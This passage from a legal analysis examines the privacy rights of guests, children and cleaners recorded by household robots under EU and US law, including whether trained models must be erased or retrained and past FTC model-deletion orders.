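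The company can inform Wim in layers, an approach from the EDPB's guidelines that the Court accepted. A warning sign gives the most important points, and the rest is available somewhere easy to reach. The EDPB wants people to see the sign before they enter the area, and wants it to include anything that might surprise them. For Wim, the surprising part is that a company will keep the video and train on it, so a sign that said only "camera in use" would leave out what he most needs to know.

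The company could supply a door sign with a code that links to the full notice, and have the robot announce the recording when somebody new comes into view. Lotte could put up the sign, but the company would remain responsible if she forgot. A more reliable design would pause recording whenever the robot detected an additional person, and resume after the announcement. The operator could still use the live picture during the pause. NEO's coloured rings, which show when an operator has taken over, would not be enough because they don't show who keeps the video or why.

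Unless Wim is notified, his other rights are close to useless, because he has no reason to think the company has data about him. If he finds out, he can complain to the Belgian data protection authority without hiring a lawyer. The *Ryneš* case started when one of the people on the video took a question to a regulator.

### What camera makers tell bystanders now

Liu and colleagues collected documents from about 100 smart-home brands and examined 20 makers of doorbells and cameras in detail, choosing well-known companies active in both Europe and the United States. They rated each privacy policy "yes", "partial" or "no" on six points. All 20 scored "yes" on four of them: the data they collect, the owner's control over that data, storage and sharing, and compliance with privacy law.

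The policies did much worse on the other two points, which concerned bystanders. Eleven clearly stated that the product might record people who don't use it, five did so partly and four not at all. (The paper's text calls the brands that mention bystanders a minority, which doesn't match its own table.) None of the 20 had a full mechanism for informing bystanders or letting them object. Eight had a partial one, usually an instruction to the owner to put up a notice or get consent, and 12 had nothing.

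Ten of the policies contained what Liu and colleagues call disclaimers. Netatmo tells owners they must inform their visitors. EZVIZ makes users warrant that other people have approved the sharing of their information. SimpliSafe makes the owner "solely responsible" for the lawfulness of a recording. These clauses don't explain how an owner should get valid consent from a delivery driver.

An older study that Liu and colleagues cite found that only two of 17 device makers mentioned bystander privacy. The two samples differ, so 11 out of 20 isn't proof of an improvement. A third study, which He and colleagues summarise, covered 2,442 smart-home device policies but did not look specifically at bystanders. About one vendor in ten had no privacy policy, and 44% did not explicitly address how they handled device data. He and colleagues found no bystander controls in the Chinese apps they reviewed.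 They note that China's privacy law has no special category for bystanders, but its general rules still protect anyone whose data a device collects. The GDPR also has no special category for bystanders and protects them through its general rules.

This research covers what companies write, and their practice may be better or worse. None of it covers household robots, and it probably gives too favourable a picture of robot makers. A doorbell company can argue that it only stores clips for the owner, but a company that trains on the footage is a controller and, under the body-camera ruling, has to inform bystanders itself. Liu and colleagues listed bystander information as recommended rather than mandatory, which is now too lenient for such a company.

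### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify several digital laws, including the GDPR. Two of the proposed changes matter to Wim. A new Article 88c would name legitimate interests as a basis for developing and operating AI. The proposal would also have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might not be personal for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could.

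The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected the new definition. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they had opposed it since February 2026, with support from the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor. They were less consistent about AI. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described a draft that explicitly opposed Article 88c. By September, the draft mentioned legitimate interests for AI only in the preamble, which the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) said did not give businesses enough certainty. The Council's agreed position, announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), restored the AI provision as Article 88bis.

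Under that article, a company could rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when it develops or operates an AI system. noyb, the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would automatically put AI companies' interests first, even over people who had never been their customers. Wim is such a person. But Cornelißen argues in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that companies would still have to weigh their interests against other people's, because that is part of the legal basis the article refers to.

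Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better. If it is right, the company that recorded Lotte's dinner would no longer have to argue that AI training is a legitimate interest, but it would still have to explain why it needed Wim's face. noyb's worry is more convincing as a prediction about practice, because companies weigh the interests themselves and a guest who doesn't know about the video can't challenge the result. The Council's text also requires safeguards and a right to object for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. noyb dismisses this as a repetition of existing law. That's true for processing based on legitimate interests, but the general right to object doesn't currently cover processing based on consent or a contract, so customers like Lotte might gain a little.

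The Council would also allow sensitive data in training material if they got there incidentally. But a company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. This would help robot makers a great deal with footage that happens to show someone's prayer or insulin. It would also create work for them, because labelling staff look through the footage and will find sensitive data.

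A new Article 25a keeps part of the rejected definition. Cornelißen explains that pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that could not identify the people in it, but would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who could. A contractor working on a company's behalf would always stay under the GDPR. The robot company's labelling vendor therefore couldn't use this rule, but an outside lab that bought blurred footage without addresses might. Removing Lotte's address from a clip that still showed Wim's face would achieve little, since his face identifies him.

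None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany objected mainly over trade secrets and cookie rules. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission.

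## What rights does United States law give the people recorded?

A dinner guest in San Francisco has far fewer rights over a robot's footage than Wim has in Antwerp. Congress has never passed a general privacy law that covers household footage, so a person's rights depend on the state, the size of the company, and whether the robot records sound or measures faces. California has one of the stronger state laws, but Tau is very probably too small for it to apply.

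States have been passing their own consumer privacy laws. American Legal Blogger's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026) counts four new ones this year. TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), a guide to all 24 laws, finds that nearly all of them let people see, correct, delete and copy the data a company holds about them. State officials do nearly all the enforcement, because most of the laws don't let individuals sue.

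The SECURE Data Act, a federal bill, would probably override the state consumer privacy laws and possibly some narrower ones, and it gives individuals no right to sue (IAPP, *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*). It was introduced on 21 April and is listed as pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB8413*, 2026). Members split on party lines at a hearing in June (StateScoop, *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act*, 2026), so the bill may not get much further.

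### California's privacy law and who escapes it

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a consumer is any resident of the state, whether or not they have bought anything. A guest, a neighbour or a nanny therefore counts, but a friend visiting from Nevada doesn't. TeachPrivacy points out that California is also unusual in covering people at work. Most other states exclude anyone acting in a commercial or employment context, so a nanny on duty in those states would probably have no rights over the footage, although the family would.

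The act applies only to some businesses. A company has to meet at least one of three tests:

- it had annual gross revenue above $26.625 million in the previous calendar year;
- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year;
- it earns at least half its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Tau has done a couple of hundred cleanings. Even at $100 each, those would bring in only about $20,000, and Tau would need more than 266,000 such visits in a year to meet the revenue threshold. It also says it doesn't sell customers' data. 1X would meet the threshold by selling 1,332 NEOs at $20,000 each. If a large company bought Tau, the old footage could also come under the act.

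The act would cover a company, however small its income, if more than half of that income came from selling household video that still identified people. Blurring faces might not be enough to avoid coverage, because the company has to make sure nobody can reasonably link the video to a person or household.

### What a Californian could ask for

If the act did apply, its right to know would let people ask for the personal information a company has collected *about* them, but its right to delete would cover only what the company has collected *from* them. This difference matters most when a company buys data. A lab that bought a clip of a guest from a cleaning company could argue that it didn't have to delete the clip because it had collected nothing from the guest.

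The argument is much weaker for the company whose robot did the filming. The act's definition of collecting includes receiving information passively and observing someone's behaviour, which fairly describes what a robot's camera does. A guest should therefore be able to ask the robot company for deletion, though no court seems to have decided this for household video.

Some exceptions would help the company. It can keep information for internal uses that fit what the person expects from their relationship with it. Tau's customers know about the training, so a company as open about it as Tau could try to use this exception against a customer. The exception would work badly against a guest, who has no relationship with the company. The act also excludes "household data" from the rights to know and delete without defining the phrase, and a company might argue that it covers video of an empty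 kitchen.

A company may refuse a request if it can't verify who is asking, and a guest has no account. The guest could give the address and date and send a photograph to help the company find the footage, but that means handing over more personal information to have some deleted. A request for a copy is harder still, since the video also shows the host and the inside of the host's home.

The right to limit use covers sensitive information, such as health details, religious beliefs and biometric data that identify someone. People can tell a company to use it only for what an average customer would expect of the service. But the right doesn't apply if the company isn't trying to infer anything about the person, so it probably doesn't cover footage of a prescription bottle on a counter the robot is learning to wipe. Since January 2026, state regulations have also treated information about children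 as sensitive if the company knows they are under 16, with the same exception.

California lets companies process sensitive data until somebody objects, whereas most of the other states require consent first. Maryland has the strictest rule. According to TeachPrivacy, companies there may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary for the product or service a person requested, even with that person's consent. Training a future robot is not strictly necessary to provide the cleaning a person requested.

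The most useful rule for guests may be a general one in California's regulations, which require a company either to use personal data only for purposes the people concerned would reasonably expect or to get their consent. Few guests would expect their faces to be used for training, so a company above the size threshold that did this would have a serious problem, as it would under the GDPR.

The guest could complain to the state's privacy agency but not sue over any of this. California allows private lawsuits only after data breaches, and only for listed kinds of data, such as a name together with an identity number. Ordinary video isn't on the list, so even customers whose kitchen footage leaked might have no claim under the act. (Whether the right to delete reaches a trained model is a separate question, which turns partly on a 2024 amendment known as AB 1008.)

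Tau's customers can still rely on its promise to delete footage. The Federal Trade Commission and the state can act against a company of any size that breaks its published privacy promises. This can also benefit guests, but only for what the promise covers, and Tau can change the promise.

### Face templates in Illinois and Texas

Illinois has no general consumer privacy law, but companies probably fear its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) more than any other American privacy law. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a private company of any size must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. A parent signs the release for a child.

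Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, anyone whose rights a company violates can sue, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they need not show actual harm. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. If a robot scanned a family of four on 50 weekly visits, the minimum damages for negligence would have been $200,000. In August 2024 the legislature amended the law so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. The family would now get $4,000, or $20,000 if the company had been reckless.

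BIPA excludes photographs. Courts have generally read the law as not covering ordinary pictures, though it may cover measurements that software takes from them. If Tau opened in Chicago and kept its promise never to build face templates, it could therefore store unblurred video of every guest there without getting signed releases under BIPA. If it began matching faces across visits, it would need a release from everyone the robot recorded.

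The closest precedent for a guest recorded by a home robot is *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's software converted each face it found into a string of numbers to compare with its users' templates. The court accepted that BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law, protects people who have no account. Zellmer still lost, because those numbers could not identify him. On this reasoning, software that finds a face only to blur it should be safe from BIPA claims, although Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of the statute. A robot that recognised a returning visitor, such as a babysitter, would be much harder to defend.

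A litigator writing in CLM, an insurance-industry magazine, describes nine class actions over AI voiceprints that journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed in May 2026 against companies including Google, Amazon and Apple. He argues that the same reasoning would cover a household robot that scans people's faces and studies how they walk. He is right about faces if the robot measures them, but gait is less certain because BIPA's list of identifiers doesn't mention it.

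Even with a signed release, a company may not sell the templates, and it must destroy them when it has finished with them or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. A perpetual licence can't override either rule.

Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Enforcement can be expensive even for large companies. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition. But a family in Dallas would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

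Since January 2026, Texas has also exempted the training of AI models on biometric identifiers from its biometric law, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual. A robot company could therefore measure faces in its Texan footage to teach a robot where people are looking, and would need consent only if it used the measurements to identify them. Illinois has no such exception. Texas's general privacy law would not usually protect people recorded by a start-up either, because it exempts most small businesses unless they sell sensitive data.

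### Sound, silence and filming indoors

Recording laws are much older than these statutes and apply to companies of any size. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 forbids secretly recording a conversation unless at least one person in it agrees. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation.

A robot that takes voice commands might record two guests talking in the kitchen while their host, who accepted the contract, is out on the balcony. In California the recording needs both guests' agreement. Federal law requires the consent of only one participant, but the host's consent doesn't count because the host isn't part of the conversation. A guest who knows that the robot is saving sound and keeps talking has probably agreed, or at least can't call the conversation confidential, so the company's best defence is a clear announcement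 that the robot is recording.

Tau has switched off the microphones, which removes nearly all of this risk. Federal appeals courts have held that the Wiretap Act does not cover silent video, and California's rule covers communications. Tau's choice protects both the company and the people in the home.

Silent filming has weaker limits. California makes it a crime to use a camera to look into a bathroom, bedroom or other private area with intent to invade somebody's privacy. Filming by a robot sent to clean the bathroom would very rarely involve that intent. Illinois goes further for residents, making it a crime to knowingly film people in their own homes without their consent. That could protect a partner who had refused, but not a dinner guest, who doesn't live there.

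A guest in California could also sue for intrusion, which requires an invasion of a private place or matter that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), an employer had hidden a camera in an office that two women shared, to catch whoever was using a computer there at night. The state's supreme court agreed that this intruded on the women's privacy but did not find it offensive enough, partly because the employer had a good reason and never filmed them. A robot company films everyone for commercial purposes, which counts against it. But a humanoid robot is in plain view, and a guest who sees one scrubbing the sink and stays will struggle to show that the filming is highly offensive. The guest's better argument is that people can't tell from seeing a robot that a company will keep the video indefinitely and train on it.

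One federal law deals specifically with children. The litigator in CLM reads the FTC's children's privacy rule as requiring a parent's verified consent for passive data collection from anyone under 13. The rule covers only online services directed to children and companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data, so it fits a talking toy better than a cleaning service for adults. But Tau's operators watch the live picture, so Tau would find it awkward to deny knowing that a toddler was in the room. It is unsettled whether a robot that silently films the toddler has collected information online "from" the child. Parents can't sue under this rule either.

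### Police, courts and the robot's recordings

Fradella, Grispos and Joun write in *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* that laws against secret recording extend to robot vacuums, but that courts can still use the recordings as evidence. In *My fridge my witness*, Privacy International expects data from home devices to corroborate or contradict other evidence more often than to decide a case. Robot footage could easily corroborate or contradict a statement about who was in a flat at a particular time.

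Data other than pictures can also be useful evidence. *So fresh so clean* (2024), a forensic study of the Roomba's cloud data, cites earlier warnings that a robot's map of rooms and furniture could help police identify objects and work out someone's habits. Tau's depth data would be more detailed than such a map.

Police normally need a warrant to search a home. Courts have long held that people lose much of their constitutional protection over records they hand to a business, but the Supreme Court narrowed that idea in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant for a phone's long-term location history even though the phone company holds it. Video from inside a home seems at least as private, so a court would probably require a warrant if police demanded it from the robot company. Police may not need one if the company volunteers the video, because the Fourth Amendment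 restricts the government and not private companies.

The federal Stored Communications Act restricts when companies can volunteer people's stored messages and files, and it bars them from giving these to private litigants who send a subpoena. But the act applies to providers that carry or store communications for the public. It fits a doorbell company that keeps clips for the owner, but it may not cover Tau, which records the video itself and keeps it for its own purposes. If it doesn't, a spouse's lawyer in a divorce could try to subpoena the cleaning footage directly from Tau.

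A California statute generally requires police to get a warrant before searching an electronic device or making a service provider hand over communications. Police can search a device without a warrant if whoever is entitled to possess it consents. That is the family for a NEO and presumably Tau for a Tau robot, so Tau could allow police to search a robot in a San Francisco home without the household's agreement.

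Illinois's Protecting Household Privacy Act generally requires police to get a warrant for data from household electronic devices. It has exceptions for emergencies and for the owner's consent, which is enough even if a guest objects. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3278* (2026) would add home security cameras to the law and require separate consent for each criminal investigation. The bill went to a Senate subcommittee in February.

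Early deletion is the best protection against all of these requests, because a company that receives a warrant or a subpoena has to preserve what it holds. Tau keeps video until a customer asks otherwise, so footage of a party in 2026 could still be available to a court in 2032.

### Who can demand what

The table assumes that the household is in California for the privacy act and in the relevant state for each of the other laws. It also assumes that the family employs the cleaner.

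| Person | California privacy act, if the company is large enough | Biometric law, if software makes face templates | Recording law, if the microphones are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Know, delete, limit sensitive uses | Illinois: written release, right to sue. Texas: consent, no right to sue | Little, after accepting the terms |
| Guest | The same, but must help the company to find the footage | The same as the customer | Can sue if recorded secretly |
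| Child | A parent makes the requests | A parent decides | A parent can sue for the child |
| Cleaner | The same as a guest; most other states exclude people at work | The same, though an Illinois employer can make signing a condition of the job | Can sue if recorded secretly |

Almost none of the rights in the table apply in practice to a company like Tau, which is small, makes no templates and records no sound. The customer has the contract and the company's promises, and the other three groups have an uncertain claim for intrusion.

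### Proposals in 2026

Local governments have started to regulate robots, though mostly for other reasons. San Francisco requires companies seeking a permit to test delivery robots on its pavements to have a policy on how they will use, store and protect video, according to the city code on American Legal Publishing. The code was written for pavements, but it would be odd to require such a policy for robots that film strangers on the street and not for those that film a family in its kitchen.

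San Mateo County, south of the city, has gone further. Cartwright (2026), in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*, reports that Supervisor Ray Mueller took up the issue after discussions about AI and jobs and after seeing the effects of battery fires. The supervisors unanimously backed a resolution on 11 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) lists permits, emergency kill switches, fire safety measures and tracking of lost jobs. Mueller told KQED (*San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*, 2026) that the measure wasn't meant to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it.

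On 15 September, San Mateo County supervisors voted 4–0 to advance an ordinance on autonomous robots, which still needed final adoption. Redwood City Pulse's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) reports that it would apply only in unincorporated areas, which are outside any city. TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) describes a permit for battery-powered robots that use cameras or sensors and work with some autonomy in spaces open to workers or the public.

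The ordinance may not cover private homes, since they aren't open to the public, though a lawyer might argue that a nanny makes a home a space accessible to workers. Tau's remotely controlled robots might also not count as autonomous, at least until they work alone. Even if the ordinance did cover home cleaning, the reported conditions are mainly about fires and jobs, and none gives a recorded person a right to see or delete anything. Permits would at least let the county know which companies were operating, and the county could add privacy conditions later.

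The New York State Senate's *Consumer Camera Privacy Act*, a bill, would cover any internet-connected device sold to consumers that captures video or still images of people or property. NEO would fit that definition, but Tau's robot wouldn't, because Tau sells a cleaning service and keeps the robot. According to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09267* (2026), makers would need the owner's opt-in before switching on "coordinated surveillance features", and could not disclose those features to police without a warrant. They would also have to tell owners about their data rights. FastDemocracy's *S 9267* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Senate on 2 June and went to the Assembly. Because the owner would decide whether to opt in, a guest in a New York flat would still depend on the host's decision.

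## Can the law require a trained model to be erased or retrained?

Regulators can make a company destroy a trained model. The FTC has done so several times in the United States, each time after accusing the company of misusing people's data. A guest who appears in a robot's footage has far less power. In Europe the guest can ask for the model to be erased or retrained, but the outcome depends on whether its weights still hold information about them and on how much retraining would cost.

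### What Lotte and Wim could ask for

Suppose the Antwerp company trains a model on the video of Lotte's dinner, with her consent, and Wim finds out a month later. Both now want the company to delete the video and whatever the model learned from it.

If Lotte withdraws her consent under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, the company needs another legal basis to keep using her data. Wim never consented, so the company has presumably relied on legitimate interests, and he can object under Article 21. He must give reasons related to his own situation, for example that a violent former partner is looking for him. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh his.

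The right to erasure in Article 17 applies, among other cases, when somebody withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains, when an objection succeeds, or when the processing was unlawful. Wim would probably rely on unlawfulness, because the company would struggle to justify training on his face. Exceptions include legal claims, freedom of expression, and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. The GDPR's preamble counts privately funded research and technological development as research, so a robot company might try that exception, though the argument would be weak for a model it already sells as a product.

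These rights apply to the stored video much as they do to any other file. The company may not know which clips show Wim, and *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority CNIL, does not require companies to keep identifying details just to answer such requests. But Wim can help the company find him, for instance by sending a photograph, which the company may use only for that purpose. The company also has to tell anyone who received the footage about the deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

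Wim's rights extend to the model only if it contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

### Do weights contain personal data?

The strongest argument that the law cannot require this comes from a German regulator, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, whose *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. Software cuts training text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's weights to reflect how these tokens tend to follow one another. The weights link "Mü" to "ller" because the two often occur together in German, regardless of which Müller the text was about.

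The Hamburg regulator then compared this with data the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Those point to a particular person or their property, whereas a fragment of a word does not.

Researchers have nevertheless made language models repeat training text, including personal details. The regulator replied that these attacks would not count as a realistic way of identifying anyone, because they take expertise and time, need the original training data to check the results, and may be illegal in Germany. One team had spent only about $200 on queries, not counting the researchers' work or the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison.

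If the regulator was right, people could demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the language model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

The argument about fragments seems weak to me. The numbers in a compressed photograph also mean nothing separately, but together they are still a photograph of someone. The regulator anticipated a version of this objection and answered that no key can restore the whole training set from a model the way a key restores an encrypted file. But even a single reproduced picture of Wim would be a problem for him. The point about needing the training data is better, though it works less well for Wim's face, which his friends could recognise, than for a stranger's kitchen, which an attacker could not.

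The EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of any person in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including someone who gets hold of the model through a leak. A model built to reproduce a particular person, such as a copy of somebody's voice, can never count as anonymous.

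A company that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. Regulators can look at whether it filtered the training data, used differential privacy, and tested the model against attacks such as membership inference. A good test result shows only that the model resists the attacks that were tried. If the company's documents don't support its claim, the regulator can find that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

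According to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection helped draft the opinion and accepts that it replaces the 2024 argument. In practice, the regulator still concentrates on the software around the model. When it audited LLMoin, a text assistant for the city's administration, it accepted a denylist outside the model as a way to carry out objections and erasure requests. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), starts instead from the view that language models can reproduce personal information word for word.

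### What California's law covers

California settled part of the question by statute. AB 1008, signed on 28 September 2024, amended the state's consumer privacy act to say that personal information can exist in many formats. A memo by the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2024), quotes the list of formats from the July version of the bill, which includes paper documents, vinyl records and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

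An earlier version of the law referred instead to the "model weights of artificial neural networks", according to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The change matters a good deal for robots because the question under the law as passed is what the system can produce, rather than what its weights hold.

The technology industry asked the governor to veto the bill. The trade association CCIA (2024) said it was inaccurate to treat an AI system as a format for personal information, like a video tape, and objected that the bill never defined "AI systems". Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, also found the law ambiguous. For example, it doesn't explain how to delete somebody from a model. California's regulations let a company answer a deletion request by de-identifying or aggregating the information, so a developer could argue that training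 had already aggregated it. That argument would be hard to defend if the system could still generate a recognisable picture of the person.

### Movements and pictures

None of these regulators had home robots in mind. The table applies their tests to a policy that outputs only movements and to a world model that generates video. It assumes that a company trained both on unblurred footage from many homes.

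| Test | Movement policy | Video-generating world model |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg's 2024 argument | No personal data, if the argument extends beyond language | The same, though less convincing if a face comes out |
| EDPB's test, which the CNIL follows | Probably anonymous, if the company can document it | Probably not anonymous unless thorough testing shows otherwise |
| California's AB 1008 | Probably outside the law | Covered if it can generate a recognisable real person |

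Membership inference, which tests whether a particular recording was used in training, makes it difficult to argue that the movement policy is anonymous, but the attack needs the original recording. The EDPB's test for anonymity includes the means available to the company itself, so deleting the footage would make the policy easier to defend as anonymous.

If a company adapted a policy to Lotte's flat alone, however, the extra weights would probably be personal data about her, because the company knows whose flat it is and a robot's movements can reveal a floor plan. Those weights would also be easy to delete.

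The EDPB's test is much harder for the world model to pass, because generators can reproduce pictures that appear repeatedly in their training data. The model would fail if it had memorised even one weekly customer's family portrait. The CNIL recommends strong filters around a model, but the EDPB also considers people who get direct access to the weights and could bypass those filters.

Under California's test, whether the law covers a model's weights could oddly depend on the program that runs them. A robot that uses its world model only to plan keeps the predicted pictures inside the machine and outputs only movements, so the system arguably can't output personal information. The same weights would fall under the law in a program that displayed the video.

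### When does a company have to retrain?

Even if Wim's data are in the model, the company doesn't always have to remove them. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against the practical difficulty and cost of the remedy. In one of its examples, a developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure's data from a large language model trained on many public sources, because retraining is extremely expensive. In another, a person discovers that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of their claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

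Wim's case is closer to the insurance claimant's, since he is a private person recorded in a private flat. Before deciding, the company has to find out whether the model retained anything about him. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI set up a procedure for querying their models. With a world model, the company could input the first image from the dinner and check whether Wim appears in the frames it generates. If the company can't determine whether the model retained his data, it should tell him so.

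The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy and lets companies handle requests in batches. A company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the work is complex or there are many requests. The full three months are just long enough for quarterly retraining. A robot company's training runs probably cost far less than those of a huge language model, so it would also find it harder than the model's developer to argue that retraining is disproportionately expensive.

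When retraining is disproportionate or has to wait, the company can filter the model's output instead. The CNIL prefers a general rule to a list of people who have objected. Such a rule could remove all personal data that the system was not meant to produce. A list needs protection too, and filtering with it can change the outputs in ways that help an attacker work out who is on it. A movement policy's output contains hardly anything to filter, so the realistic remedy is to leave the dinner footage out of the next training run.

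A company can retrain a model without Wim's footage only if it still has everyone else's. Destroying recordings after each run protects people better in most respects, but it makes this retraining impossible. The CNIL doesn't require companies to keep training data for this purpose if they cannot identify the people in it. It also advises companies to tell people whether a request covers the footage, the model or both, which Tau's statement about un-training roughly does. The CNIL's guidance doesn't bind the Belgian authority that would handle Wim's complaint, although both authorities follow the EDPB's opinion.

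### If the training was unlawful

A regulator can go further than Wim can. According to the EDPB, authorities that find an infringement can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, so an authority should consider the risk to the people recorded, how serious the infringement was, how much data it involved and whether retraining would correct it.

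The EDPB also considered models that were trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data and the same company keeps using it, the data protection authority decides case by case whether that later use is lawful. If the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, the original breach counts against it.

If another company takes over the model, it must check how the developer trained it. A care home operator that licensed the Antwerp company's world model couldn't ignore a ruling that the training had been illegal. The Hamburg regulator thinks such checks are hardly possible for large language models, whose training text comes from all over the web. The checks should be much easier for robot models, because the developer knows which homes its footage came from.

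If an unlawfully trained model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, and the unlawful training doesn't affect that use. Authorities can still act against the training itself. But a company that builds movement policies could film thousands of guests unlawfully, delete the footage and have a good argument for keeping the robot's new skills.

### What the FTC has made companies destroy

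The FTC issued the first American model deletion order in 2019. It required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had already collapsed, to destroy the Facebook data it had obtained by deception and any algorithms derived from that data.

A case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, followed in 2021. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, the FTC said that the company had deceived people about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of users who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and, as Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains, the models it had developed from users' pictures. By then the company had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision. It said that its latest facial recognition model used no data from Ever's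 users, so the order probably did it little harm.

In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms built from them. Companies under such orders report to the FTC on what they have done, but the agency doesn't normally publish the reports, so outsiders can rarely tell how much a company destroyed.

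The closest case to home robots is the FTC's 2023 case against Ring. The FTC alleged that any employee or contractor could watch customers' private videos, and that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bathrooms and bedrooms. Hackers had also got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. The FTC also alleged that Ring had used videos to train algorithms without consent, relying on a line in its terms about "product improvement and development".

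Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million without admitting the allegations. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth describes a duty to delete recordings that staff had reviewed and labelled for research, along with any models developed from that work. The court order, published by the FTC (2023), limits this duty to recordings from before March 2018 and to models that Ring had identified or could reasonably identify. That limit could reward poor record-keeping, because a robot company that never noted which visits went into which model could say it was unable to identify the affected models.

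The FTC's 2023 Alexa settlement was milder on this point. Amazon had to delete certain children's recordings and location data and could not train on them, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023).

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that staff had followed or searched innocent customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images or models to delete them.

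### Orders since 2025

The FTC now seems reluctant to ask for model deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos in 2014, in breach of its privacy policy. The settlement forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices but doesn't require any deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador, who said on the same day that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The FTC still orders companies to delete data, though. In June it told an education technology company to delete what it no longer needed after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

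Clarifai, the company that received OkCupid's photos, deleted them anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC in April. It then told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai didn't say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, and after twelve years they may have had little value.

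In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model built with data on about 40 million users of Kakao Pay, a payment app. The regulator found that Kakao Pay had passed the data to Alipay without the users' consent. The model scored how likely customers were to have enough money for purchases from Apple. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay and Apple.

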